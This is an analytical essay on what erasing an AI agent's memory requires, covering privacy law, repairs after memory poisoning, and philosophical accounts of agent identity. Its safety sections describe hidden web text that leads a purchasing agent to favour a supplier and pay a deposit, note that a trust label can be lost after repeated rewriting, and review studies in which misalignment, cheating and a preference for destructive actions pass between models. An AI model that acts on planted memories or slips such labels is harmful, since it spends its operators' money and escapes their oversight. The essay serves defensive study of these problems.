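The best-known version of the right to be forgotten is a right to suppression. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, though the pages stay online. In 2019, the court held that Google had to remove such links from the European versions of its search engine but not worldwide. It also required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching from the EU from reaching the links.

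This is a retrieval standard that limits only what someone in the EU can find by searching Google for a person's name. A journalist who knows the newspaper's address can still find the article.

An assistant's provider differs from a search engine because it holds the information itself and the public interest does not usually require it to keep Dana's plan. An instruction such as "Don't mention this again" may spare her an embarrassing remark in front of a colleague, but it is not erasure.

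The EDPB's test for trained models is based on what people can get out of them. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from the model or obtain them through ordinary questions, even by accident. Under California's definition of personal information, as amended from January 2025, such information can similarly exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it. Neither test depends on whether the data changed the model in other ways.

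### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in cases against particular companies. Everalbum ran an app for storing photos and promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete three kinds of data:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
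- face embeddings, the numerical descriptions of faces, that it had made without users' express consent
- any models and algorithms that it had developed even partly with users' photos or videos

A 2022 settlement with the weight-loss company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, applied the same idea to algorithms built on data the company had unlawfully collected from children.

These orders come closest to an influence standard, because a company has to give up a model even if nobody could extract a photo from it. But like the closure, they depend on whether the data went into the model, not on whether it changed the model. Everalbum had to delete even a model that would have been identical without its customers' data.

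The orders also do not require the company to be in the state it would have been in without the data. Everalbum's engineers could keep what they had learned about building such models, and the company could train a new one on photos it was allowed to use.

Deleting a whole model is also too drastic for ordinary requests. Bogen and colleagues think that doing so because one person exercised the right to erasure would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17. Hutson and colleagues want the remedy to depend on how serious the violation is, with targeted unlearning in some cases and deletion of the model in others. A proportionate remedy is easier with an agent's memory, because a provider can delete one person's summary without affecting anyone else's.

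European regulators can also order a company to delete a model, according to Opinion 28/2024. But under the opinion, if a company that trained a model unlawfully can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, so the earlier violation should not affect that use. An FTC order like Everalbum's would still require the company to delete the model.

### What regulators have punished so far

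Sun and colleagues collected 4,206 decisions that regulators and courts issued in the GDPR's first five years and studied the 205 that found a violation of the right to erasure. About 55% of those 205 ended in a warning or criticism without a fine, and the fines in the rest averaged €1.09 million.

Most of the violations had little to do with how thoroughly a company erased data. In 54 cases the company never replied, and in 25 it replied late. In another 78 it misapplied the exceptions in the GDPR or other laws. Only 23 cases came from systems that could not delete properly, failed to pass a deletion on, or had a database design that prevented deletion. In 17 more, the company said it had erased the data but had done nothing.

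Sun and colleagues identified 15 kinds of failure, none of which concerns summaries, profiles or models derived from the erased data. This is weak evidence that companies handle such data correctly. Sun and colleagues point out that a person notices at once when a company doesn't reply, while a failure deep in its storage is harder to detect. Dana would have no reason to complain about a profile note she had never seen.

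The next year's 40 decisions fitted the same categories. In 32 of them, a company could have avoided the violation by learning from an earlier case with the same fault. In one such earlier case, France's regulator fined Brico Privé, a French online shop, €500,000 for deactivating customers' accounts but keeping their data. A provider that hides a deleted message from the user but leaves it in the memory store takes a similar risk.

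### Which standard each rule supports

| Rule | What the company has to achieve | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR definition of personal data | Nobody is reasonably likely to connect what remains with the person | Retrieval, for the person's identity |
| EU rulings on search engines | People in the EU who search for the name do not find the link | Retrieval, for one kind of user |
| EDPB opinion on models | Nobody is likely to extract or obtain the training data | Retrieval |
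| UK and California rules on backups | The data stay unused until the company deletes them | Influence, for a limited time |
| FTC orders | No model built even partly on the data survives | Influence, but traced through what went into the model |

No EU rule states whether a request to erase one record extends to memories derived from it, or how to treat a summary that mixes that record with others. It is also unclear how much of a model's training has to be undone. The EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) ask whether a company that repairs faulty training data under the Act must also remove the effect of those data from models it has already trained.

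None of these rules requires the never-exposed standard, and one duty conflicts with it. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies, and the EDPB recommends that companies verify each erasure and be able to prove it. Dana's provider therefore has good reason to keep a log entry showing that it processed her request on day 30. That entry would not exist if the assistant had never received the message.

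The log must not repeat what she wanted erased. Sun and colleagues report that Belgium's regulator reprimanded a company in 2022 for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. A log entry with the date and the outcome, but nothing about her job, would meet the influence standard and still let the provider prove what it did.

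## Which standard a safety reset requires

Privacy law gives a person grounds to have a memory erased. An operator can also have grounds to erase a memory if it makes an agent unsafe. The memory may be false, someone may have planted it to change what the agent does, or it may contain dangerous knowledge that nobody should be able to get from the agent.

### False, planted and dangerous memories

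A false memory often needs to be corrected rather than erased. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a supplier's document about a temporary payment procedure ending on 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the end date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The operator wants the old procedure to stop affecting payments, which is what the influence standard requires. Making the agent match a twin that never read the document would be a poor goal, because the twin could not recognise a late invoice that still quoted the old account.

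Correcting a record also leaves more to rebuild from than deleting it. On a tool-use benchmark, the MemoRepair system of Zhao and colleagues rebuilt and returned to service 45.1% of the repairable items after a correction, compared with 22.4% after a deletion. On long-running tasks, it did so for 33.1% after a correction and 5.1% after a deletion.

A planted memory may be true. For example, someone who wants to attract orders to a supplier might plant the accurate statement that it delivers quickly. No fact check would catch this, so the operator has to judge the memory by where it came from and then end its influence.

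Matching the never-exposed twin has a drawback here too, because the twin is as easy to mislead as the original agent was. If the page with the planted text is still online, the reset agent can read it again the next day. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) treats fixing the exploited weakness as part of removing an attack.

A safety reset for dangerous knowledge requires the retrieval standard. The reset aims to prevent any user from getting the knowledge from the agent, however the agent learned it, so it targets a fact or skill rather than a particular record.

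### A sealed copy for investigators

Once Dana's message is erased at her request, nobody should be able to read it, but after an attack, investigators need to read the planted text. It can show how the attacker reached the agent, which other agents may have read the same page, and which decisions to review. Engineers can also test whether a new filter would have caught it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework* (2024) recommends that organisations preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect about an incident.

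The operator therefore has to keep the record recoverable for investigators but not for the agent. Hiding the record from the agent's search is not enough if another tool can open the same file. A safer arrangement is to encrypt the copy, give the key only to the investigators, and store it where neither the agent nor its backup software can reach it. Investigators can still accidentally return the planted text to the agent's context, for example by pasting it into a support ticket that the agent reads.

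The sealed copy should include the derived memories, the log of contexts and the saved states, because without them nobody can check later how far the influence spread. A signed log can help show that nobody has altered the copy. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), every memory has a digital signature that covers its content, and a log that only allows additions stores a fingerprint computed from that signature. Deleting a memory adds a marker to the log but leaves the fingerprint. An investigator can recompute the fingerprint from the sealed copy and compare it with the one in the log. The log does not contain the text of the memories, so it cannot replace the copy.

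If the planted text includes someone's personal data, the operator also needs a legal reason to keep it, such as the GDPR's exception for legal claims.

### A record planted on day 12 and found on day 30

At a hypothetical company, a purchasing assistant reads a web page on day 12. Someone has hidden text in the page to promote a supplier called Ardenway.

- **Day 12, at night:** The assistant's summary of the day calls Ardenway reliable. It also notes that the office has moved to the third floor, which an employee had mentioned.
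- **Day 15:** With the summary in its context, the assistant adds "try Ardenway first" to its long-term file.
- **Day 18:** An employee announces a smaller furniture budget. The assistant saves a note about it with the long-term file in its context.
- **Day 20:** The assistant orders chairs from Ardenway and pays a deposit.
- **Day 24:** Ardenway emails an invoice for the rest.
- **Day 30:** An employee discovers the hidden text.

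The operator can reset the assistant in four ways.

| Method | State afterwards | What the assistant loses | What the operator must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | It still tries Ardenway first | The page's text | The record's address |
| Remove the closure | No stored note depends on the page | Also its notes about the third floor and the budget | A complete log of what was in the context at each write |
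| Replay without the record | It has the notes it would have written without the page | Its original replies and plans from day 12 onwards | A clean save from before the page arrived, every later input, and the same model |
| Roll back to day 11 | Exactly as it was on day 11 | Everything it learned in the last 19 days | A clean save and a reliable date for the first planted record |

Deleting the record is therefore only useful when the agent has not yet written anything with the record in its context.

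If the closure is removed, the assistant loses the floor and the budget only until it writes new notes from the employees' own messages, which are outside the closure. Databases have long used this approach. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, cites an algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which first deletes every entry that a change might affect and then restores those that other entries still support. How much an agent has to restore depends on how many messages feed into each memory, as the formula given earlier shows.

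Replay restores the most, as argued earlier, but it also requires the most records. It feeds in all the later inputs unchanged, which was reasonable in Dana's case because the landlord who sent the email had done nothing wrong. Here it is risky because Ardenway may have planted the text, in which case its invoice could be a second attempt to influence the assistant. The operator should remove or screen later inputs from any source that may belong to the attacker.

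Rolling back ends the page's influence, but the result does not match the never-exposed twin, which would know about the smaller budget. The loss also grows the longer the attack goes undiscovered. If investigators knew only that the text arrived between day 5 and day 12, they would have to return to day 4 and lose 26 days. They would also have to check whether the day 4 save contained other planted records. Under NIST's framework, organisations should likewise verify backups before restoring from them. A rollback still works when the log of contexts has gaps, because nobody needs to know which memories came from which.

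Such gaps matter a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the recorded links between memories at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use after the repair. This is roughly what we would expect if the software could find each item only through an unbroken chain of 19 links. If a fraction *q* of all links is missing, the share of items that it fails to find is then

$$1-(1-q)^{19}.$$

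| Links missing | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 31.9% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 62.3% | 61.8% |

The value nineteen is only a fit to the measurements, but the formula shows why a log that is 99% complete can still miss a sixth of the closure. An operator who suspects such gaps has good reason to prefer a rollback and can re-enter the genuine messages by hand afterward.

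Whatever the method, the operator should stop the agent from using the suspect memories before repairing them. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, skipping this step cut the repair time by almost half but left every affected item in use until the repair was finished. They also found that rebuilt items need more than one kind of check. The false-pass rate was 88.6% when only format was checked, 29.8% when only task performance was checked, and zero with the full set of checks.

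### Asking the agent to clean up, or limiting what it can do

An operator without these logs may ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, with 310 cases each. The planted content got into memory and stayed there in 84.2% of cases. They then asked the agent for a general cleanup, without mentioning the planted content. On average, the agents removed or neutralised that content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the required harmless memories in only 56.1%.

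The results also depended on the combination of language model, memory system and agent framework. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the memory system A-MEM achieved a full repair in 93.3% of cases in the OpenClaw framework but 24.0% in Hermes. A good result for a memory system in one product is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another. The test examined only what was in memory after the repair, not whether the repaired agents behaved like agents that had never read the planted text.

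MemLineage leaves suspect memories in place but restricts what the agent can do with them. Each memory has a trust label. If an untrusted web page influenced a note strongly enough, the note inherits the page's label. The agent can still recall the note, but the software blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that rely on it. This satisfies the influence standard only for the blocked actions. The purchasing assistant could still recommend Ardenway to an employee, who might then place the order.

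Repeated rewriting can also remove the label. The software estimates each memory's influence on the next as a number between 0 and 1, and passes the label on only if the number is above a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimate is 0.9 when the agent first rewrites a text and falls by 30% with each further rewriting. With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains through four rewritings, because 0.9 × 0.7³ is about 0.31. At the fifth, the estimate falls to 0.22 and the software treats the note as trusted. Counting everything in the context as a full influence avoids the problem but labels many harmless notes as untrusted.

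In tests with a scripted agent, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack that Ouyang and Hou tried, while signatures alone stopped one. But these tests cannot show how often the influence estimates would be too low for text that a real model wrote freely.

### Actions already taken

None of the four resets cancels the chairs or returns the deposit. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends memory repair to actions. When an operator withdraws a belief, its software also withdraws the beliefs derived from it, sets aside the affected summaries for rebuilding, and lists the actions that relied on it. The software records which of those actions someone has to reverse, and records the irreversible ones as lasting effects.

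Li and colleagues had a program check 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found no case in which this bookkeeping missed a recorded item. But the software does not reverse anything in the outside world, and it cannot find a memory whose origin nobody recorded. It also classifies tools as reversible or not in advance, and that classification would be wrong for the chairs if Ardenway refunds deposits for only a week.

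*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) adds a way to repair work that is still in progress. The method traces which plans and tool results depended on the faulty memory, keeps those with independent support, and repeats the others. The purchasing assistant would repeat a price comparison that had considered only Ardenway, but keep the room measurements.

As with Dana's deposit, the assistant needs a record of the order so it doesn't buy the chairs twice. A plain entry such as "chairs ordered on day 20, deposit paid, order under review" is enough. The entry should not repeat the reasons the assistant gave for choosing Ardenway.

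### When matching a never-exposed model is too weak

Suppose an agent has saved instructions for making something dangerous, and the operator resets it by replaying its history without them. The reset meets the never-exposed standard if the agent now matches one whose history never included the instructions. But if the language model learned the same instructions during training, a determined user can get them from either agent, so the reset hasn't made anyone safer.

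The twin may also work out the instructions from separate facts that are harmless on their own, find them with a search tool, or learn them again from the next document it reads.

Retraining a model after removing a list of dangerous documents from its data has the same weakness, because other documents may teach the same thing. Xu and colleagues note in their survey that a capability may come from records nobody can identify. The operator therefore needs unlearning rather than untraining, as defined earlier. Zhao and colleagues' tests on skills stored as model weights include a harmless example. They scored how fully a skill had lost the material it was meant to forget, and even retraining without that material scored 91.8% rather than 100%.

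Developers can instead try to filter the whole subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in their context, for example through a search tool.

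That exception matters a great deal for agents because memory and search put information into the context, so a single saved note could give a filtered model what its training left out. The operator therefore has to clear both the weights and the store. Zhao and colleagues measured this for skills stored as weights, again with harmless material. Repairing only the store raised the forgetting score from 8.7% to 12.5%. Repairing only the weights raised it to 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used withdrawn information from the store. Repairing both raised the score to 86.4% and ended the use of withdrawn information.

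For dangerous knowledge, the operator needs an absolute limit on what anyone can get out of the agent, regardless of what its twin would reveal. Lin and colleagues' measure, the highest recovery over every route, is suitable. The operator also has to decide how much effort to assume from an attacker, including whether the attacker can train the model further. Although filters on the agent's answers do not satisfy a privacy request, they are a reasonable part of the solution here because the harm comes from what the agent reveals. Filters give no protection once an attacker has the weights and can run the model without them.

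### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The page may still influence the purchasing assistant after a reset, even if an operator reads everything left in the assistant's memory and finds no mention of Ardenway. Research on training language models shows how this can happen.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers alone. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that this second copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a copy that hadn't been trained on them. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

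In an experiment described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a model trained on numbers from a cat-loving model chose cats in 91.1% of answers. A model trained on numbers from an ordinary model chose cats in 2.9%, about the same as with no training, so the training process itself does not explain the effect.

Text that contradicts a trait can also transmit it. Gisler and colleagues had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences, and removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the original sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

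More serious traits can also pass between models. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained an agent to prefer deleting things, then collected its work on safe tasks and discarded every example that mentioned deletion. A model trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% before training. The figure ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used numbers to transfer a tendency to cheat at chess, which raised cheating from 10.9% to 58.3% of games. They also transferred part of a skill that the second model had lacked, but only by training it on the first model's word probabilities, not just its text. Filtering out documents that mention a dangerous skill may therefore not be enough if a model with that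 skill wrote the remaining ones.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and concluded that the add-on method causes it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this conclusion goes too far. With 25,800 number sequences, a model with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained one. But full training also transmitted the preference when they used far more data. The transfer is also strongest when both models start from the same base model.

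All these experiments involved training. The purchasing assistant's weights stay fixed, so it cannot pick up a trait this way by reading its own notes. But Cloud and colleagues' first model favored owls only because its context included an instruction to love them, and the purchasing assistant similarly had "try Ardenway first" in its context from day 15. If the provider trains a later model on the assistant's transcripts, removing those that mention Ardenway may not be enough to keep the preference out of that model. It is safer to leave out everything the assistant wrote while the page or anything derived from it was in its context.

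Harmless text can also affect an agent whose weights are fixed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents stored instructions for ordinary tasks and then made harmful requests. The share of runs with an unsafe action rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, although someone reading the instructions would have found nothing harmful to delete. Checking each action before the agent carried it out lowered the share of unsafe runs by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

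Testing behaviour can also miss influence. One of Nief and colleagues' models chose wolves 97.9% of the time under the standing instructions used in its training, and 0.9% of the time under different ones. Feng and colleagues found models that did not name their animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in answers to everyday questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model given corrective training gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of standard test questions, but gave many more on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled the original harmful data. A tester should therefore recreate the conditions under which the agent met the planted text. For the purchasing assistant, this means giving it real orders to place, with the same tools and instructions as on day 12, and comparing the suppliers it chooses with those chosen by an agent that never read the page.

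## Which standard claims about an agent's identity require

After an erasure, people also make claims about the agent itself. Dana may ask whether she is still talking to the same assistant. Her provider may tell her the assistant that knew her plan is gone. If someone deletes too much and repairs the damage from a backup, the provider may say it has restored her old assistant. These are separate claims about identity, and a successful erasure does not by itself establish any of them.

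"The same" has two meanings here. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a white billiard ball that someone paints red. The red ball is *numerically* identical to the white one, because there was only ever one ball, but not *qualitatively* identical, because its colour has changed. Two new white balls are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. The never-exposed standard concerns only qualitative identity. An agent that meets it is exactly like its twin, but they are still two agents.

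### What counts as the agent

An identity claim also depends on which part of the system counts as the agent. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around one running instance, the underlying model, and the persona the model presents.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a "memory thread" based on a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart although no single machine has to hold it. Similarly, different machines may write successive replies in one conversation, each receiving the earlier conversation from the machine before it. The essay adds that the philosopher Jonathan Birch identifies this approach with Parfit's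 view of personal identity and rejects it.

The choice of candidate matters to a provider that makes claims about erasure, although *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) considers the search for the right one a dead end. If the agent is the model, deleting Dana's message cannot change which agent she talks to, because the weights never held the message. If the agent is a memory thread, the deletion edits the agent. Dana's thread would have to run through the memory store, since her assistant carries information from one conversation to the next.

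### Whether the agent is the same after the deletion

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, holds that a person extends as far back as their consciousness can reach. If someone loses the memory of parts of their life "beyond a possibility of retrieving them", he holds that they are still the same human being but not the same *person* who did the forgotten things.

Under this retrieval standard, all that matters is whether the one who has forgotten can retrieve the memory. The loss must also be lasting, because Locke accepts that a memory can return after twenty years. While the night-time summary survives, Dana's assistant can still retrieve her plan. If the provider erases the closure and every backup, then by this test the assistant is no longer the one that heard the plan, but it is still the one that answered her question about notice periods on day 5.

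Locke requires a person to regard a past action as their own, as well as to have the information about it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) shows that an agent can have the information without regarding the past as its own. Its experiments used a persistent agent with a persona called Paul. Without the standing text that anchored the persona, the agent still had the memory of having been Paul, and a search of its memory would have found every record intact. But in some replies it identified itself as Claude, the underlying model, and treated "Paul" as the bot's name.

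In his essay *Memory*, Thomas Reid made the best-known objection to Locke. A boy is beaten for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the beating. Later, as a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the beating. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general cannot remember what happened to the boy, so by the same test he is not the boy.

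Dana's assistant can produce the same contradiction. On day 20 it could retrieve the day-12 message. On day 31, after a thorough erasure, it can retrieve much of day 20 but not the message. It therefore both is and is not the assistant that heard the plan. Reid concludes that memory is evidence of identity but does not create it. The editor of a modernised version defends Locke in a note, suggesting that Locke may have meant that memory is one way to establish identity, and assumed that identity passes along a chain of memories. If so, the day-31 assistant did hear the plan, and no deletion can change that.

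Parfit (1973) separates the two ideas that conflict in Reid's story. Someone who has forgotten a certain day has no direct memory connection to it. But there is still *continuity* of memory if, on every day since, they remembered the day before.

A philosopher who defines identity in terms of memory must avoid circularity, since we ordinarily say that people remember only their *own* experiences. Sydney Shoemaker's 1970 concept of quasi-memory avoids this problem. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit, defines quasi-memory as memory of something that may or may not be one's own past experience. If a provider copies Dana's memory store into a second assistant, that assistant quasi-remembers conversations it never had.

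Parfit adds other direct connections to memory, such as a belief that someone continues to hold, or an intention that they later carry out. *Connectedness* is the holding of such connections, and it comes in degrees. Let *n* be the number of connections that hold over a day, and *N* the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Connectedness is strong if

$$n \ge \tfrac{1}{2}N.$$

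*Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Under Parfit's psychological criterion, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if the two are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier one.

Suppose Dana's assistant has 500 items in memory on day 30, and each counts as one connection. Deleting the message leaves 499, or 99.8%. Deleting its closure of four items leaves 496. A closure can be much larger. Agents that summarise whole sessions can lose most of their derived memories, but their original messages and standing instructions remain. These numbers are only illustrative, because Parfit's threshold comes from human lives and nobody has established what is normal for an agent.

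Someone who accepts this account can therefore say that Dana's assistant is the same after an ordinary deletion. To support that claim, they need to measure how much of its earlier state the assistant kept, and none of the three standards measures this. For example, wiping the assistant's whole memory, including backups, would meet the retrieval and influence standards for the day-12 message. Such a wipe would fail the never-exposed standard, but that standard compares the assistant with its twin, not with its own earlier state.

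In *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, Leibniz replies to Locke that identity does not require memory. He holds that each soul keeps some effect of everything that has happened to it, usually too faint to notice, and that this connection between past and present makes it the same individual. He treats moral identity separately, saying that if he forgot his whole past, even his name, other people could tell him about it and he would keep his rights.

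The profile note "prefers short commitments" resembles one of these unnoticed effects, because it connects the assistant to the day-12 message even when nobody can recover the plan from the note. Leibniz thought a soul could never lose all such effects, but an operator can remove them from software. On his view, then, only an erasure that meets the influence standard cuts the assistant's link to that message, and the links to its other days remain.

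### Whether stricter erasure disturbs identity more

These accounts suggest that the strictest erasure may disturb the agent's identity most. Deleting one record barely reduces connectedness. Replay meets the much stricter never-exposed standard, but it rewrites every state from day 12 onwards and produces an assistant that never existed before.

The argument is weaker than it looks for qualitative identity, because a rewritten state can have the same content as the old one. Suppose that, of the 500 items on day 30, 200 date from before day 12, 180 are later messages from Dana and others, and 120 are later notes by the assistant. Replay keeps the first 200 items and all but one of the later messages, for a total of 379. If 90 of the 120 rewritten notes have the same content as before, 469 of the 500 items match, or 93.8%. Even if every note changed, 75.8% would match.

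The more the message affected the old assistant, the more any method that meets the never-exposed standard has to change the assistant. Little has to change if the message affected almost nothing, because the old assistant was already close to its twin, but if it affected almost everything, the method has to produce a very different assistant.

The argument is stronger for numerical identity. Replay starts from the state saved on day 11 and uses a log of later inputs, so the day-30 assistant contributes almost nothing to the result beyond prompting some of other people's messages, such as Dana's thanking it for its advice about the lease. Replay creates a second assistant from the same day-11 state instead of editing the existing one, as deletion does.

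Parfit describes a similar case. A machine on Earth scans a traveller and builds an exact Replica on Mars, but leaves the traveller alive with a damaged heart and a few days to live. The two can talk to each other, so they are clearly two people. Parfit nevertheless argues that having a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival, since the Replica has the traveller's memories and intentions and can finish his book.

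That consolation only partly applies to replay. The traveller's Replica remembers his life up to the scan, while the replayed assistant has a new version of the last 19 days. It can pick up the old assistant's work from day 11, but may not be able to continue what the old assistant was doing on day 30.

The replayed assistant may also have false memories of its own actions. Its files may state that it recommended a twelve-month lease on day 20, when Dana was actually advised to sign for six months. Locke saw that a mind might seem to remember doing something it never did, and he trusted the goodness of God to prevent this. The possibility of false memories is another reason to keep a separate record of past actions. Leibniz adds that people can be accountable for something they have forgotten if there is independent confirmation, which the signed lease provides here.

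So replay can disturb identity more than deletion does, but not because it meets a stricter standard. If the unwanted message had arrived on day 30, replay would have repeated only one step. A rollback to day 11 does not meet the never-exposed standard, yet it discards more of the day-30 assistant than replay does.

People who think an agent's identity depends on something other than memory can reject the argument. If the weights are the agent, replay doesn't change it, because replay uses the same weights. But this view has implausible consequences. It makes Dana's assistant the same agent as every other customer's assistant on that model, and it implies that her assistant ends when the provider upgrades the model, even if its memory and manner carry over.

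Character is a more plausible candidate. Parfit would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a very different and obnoxious character. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent designed around character that runs on a standard Claude model. At every call, the software inserts a fixed sentence about who Ada is, and a document called the Card sets out eleven values and a way of speaking. Ada also retrieves memories of past sessions, but deleting one would not change the Card.

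*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) draws on neurological cases to argue that people keep their identity through severe memory loss because it is spread over several systems. It recommends building agents the same way. But it also counts an agent as having lost its identity when it asks a question its user answered an hour ago. That makes too much of ordinary forgetting, which Parfit illustrates by pointing out that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning.

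An agent's character seems to depend partly on its memory. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave one agent either the memory or the persona of another. Across twenty pairs of agents, each change moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory moving it slightly further than persona. The two effects overlap, because each agent's persona had shaped what it wrote in its memory. The memory transplants replaced the whole memory, so they are weak evidence that removing one message would change an agent's character. But they count against the idea that an agent with an unchanged persona file must behave as the same agent.

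A third reply bases an agent's identity on its commitments. Suppose that on day 18 Dana asks her assistant to cancel her gym membership by the end of next month. The assistant agrees and also promises, without being asked, to check whether she is due a refund. Replay feeds in Dana's request again, so the new assistant will probably agree again, but it may not repeat the promise about the refund. Dana may care more about that promise than about how the assistant's memory was formed. The provider can preserve the promise by giving the new assistant a list of open promises, as long as no entry repeats the erased plan.

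| What makes it the same agent | Deleting the message | Replay from day 11 | Rollback to day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same | Same | Same |
| The character | Same, unless the message itself had shaped it | Same, unless the message or later chance events had shaped it | Same, unless it changed after day 11 |
| The commitments | All remain | The assistant may lack promises it made on its own initiative | The assistant lacks every promise made since |
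| A chain of memory from the day-30 assistant | Unbroken | Broken, because the chain runs from day 11 | Broken, because the chain runs from day 11 |

### Whether the agent that knew the plan is gone

Dana's provider may mean only that the assistant no longer remembers her plan. What this requires depends on what remembering is.

In 1966, Martin and Deutscher proposed an influential causal theory of memory. According to Michaelian and Robins in *Beyond the causal theory?*, the theory holds that someone remembers an event if they now represent it, they experienced it at the time, and a memory trace both connects the experience to the present representation and supplies the content of the memory.

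The trace distinguishes remembering from relearning. Michaelian and Robins imagine Roger, who sees a magic show and tells his friend Lane about it. An accident then destroys Roger's memory of his past, and Lane tells him about the show. Roger can now describe it, and his original experience is one of the causes, because without it Lane would have had nothing to tell him. But the causal connection runs through Lane, not through a trace in Roger, so Roger has relearned the event.

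The theory sorts what might remain in Dana's assistant after day 30:

- The night-time summary is a trace. It came from the message and states the plan, so an assistant that reads it still remembers.
- The profile note came from the message but does not represent the plan. The assistant is influenced without remembering.
- The landlord's email works like Lane's story. If the assistant learns of the move from it, that is relearning.
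- A guess based on the messages of days 5 and 8 has no connection to the day-12 message. It is an inference.

On the causal theory, the provider must therefore remove every item that both came from the message and still carries its content. A failed search is not enough, because the trace may still be there. The claim does not require the full influence standard, since the profile note can stay.

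This sorting is hard when one trace has several sources. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan describes the objection that many past experiences can shape a single trace, so the trace may not identify which one a person is remembering. Agents write such traces whenever they merge several messages into one summary.

Simulation theorists abandon the causal requirement. They hold that remembering depends on what happens during recall, not on an unbroken link to the original experience. Michaelian first defended a theory that still required some content to come from the experience. According to Michaelian and Robins, he later argued that the same mental process may be at work whether or not any content comes from the experience. On this view, a memory and an accurate reconstruction would not differ in kind.

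If that is right, an assistant that correctly reconstructs the erased day-12 conversation from other messages might count as remembering it. The provider would then also have to prevent the reconstruction, which means applying the retrieval standard to the fact as well as the record. The theory concerns human memory, and its supporters could deny that a language model's guess comes from the right kind of process. But a provider can avoid the dispute by telling Dana which records it removed and whether the assistant can still work out her plan.

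"The agent that knew this is gone" can also mean that the agent itself has ended. In *Discourse on metaphysics*, Leibniz imagines a man who suddenly becomes king of China, on condition that he forgets everything he has been. Leibniz suggests that this would have the same practical effect as destroying the man and creating a king of China in his place, so the man has no reason to want it. Leibniz limits the point to practical effects because he believes the man's soul would continue.

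Wiping an assistant's entire memory and giving the assistant to another customer resembles this case, but deleting one message does not, because the assistant keeps nearly everything else it had learned. Forgetting one event is not enough for replacement, since people do so many times a day and remain the same people.

Even a full wipe does not establish that the old assistant is gone while the provider keeps its day-29 backup, because the provider could load the backup into the same model and continue from there. The claim that the old assistant is gone therefore requires the retrieval standard, applied to the assistant's whole saved state and tested against the operator and anyone else who could run the backup. If the provider removes only the day-12 message from the backup, Dana's plan may be safe, but most of the old assistant can still return. The same requirement applies after a replay,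 which leaves the old assistant intact until the provider deletes its files.

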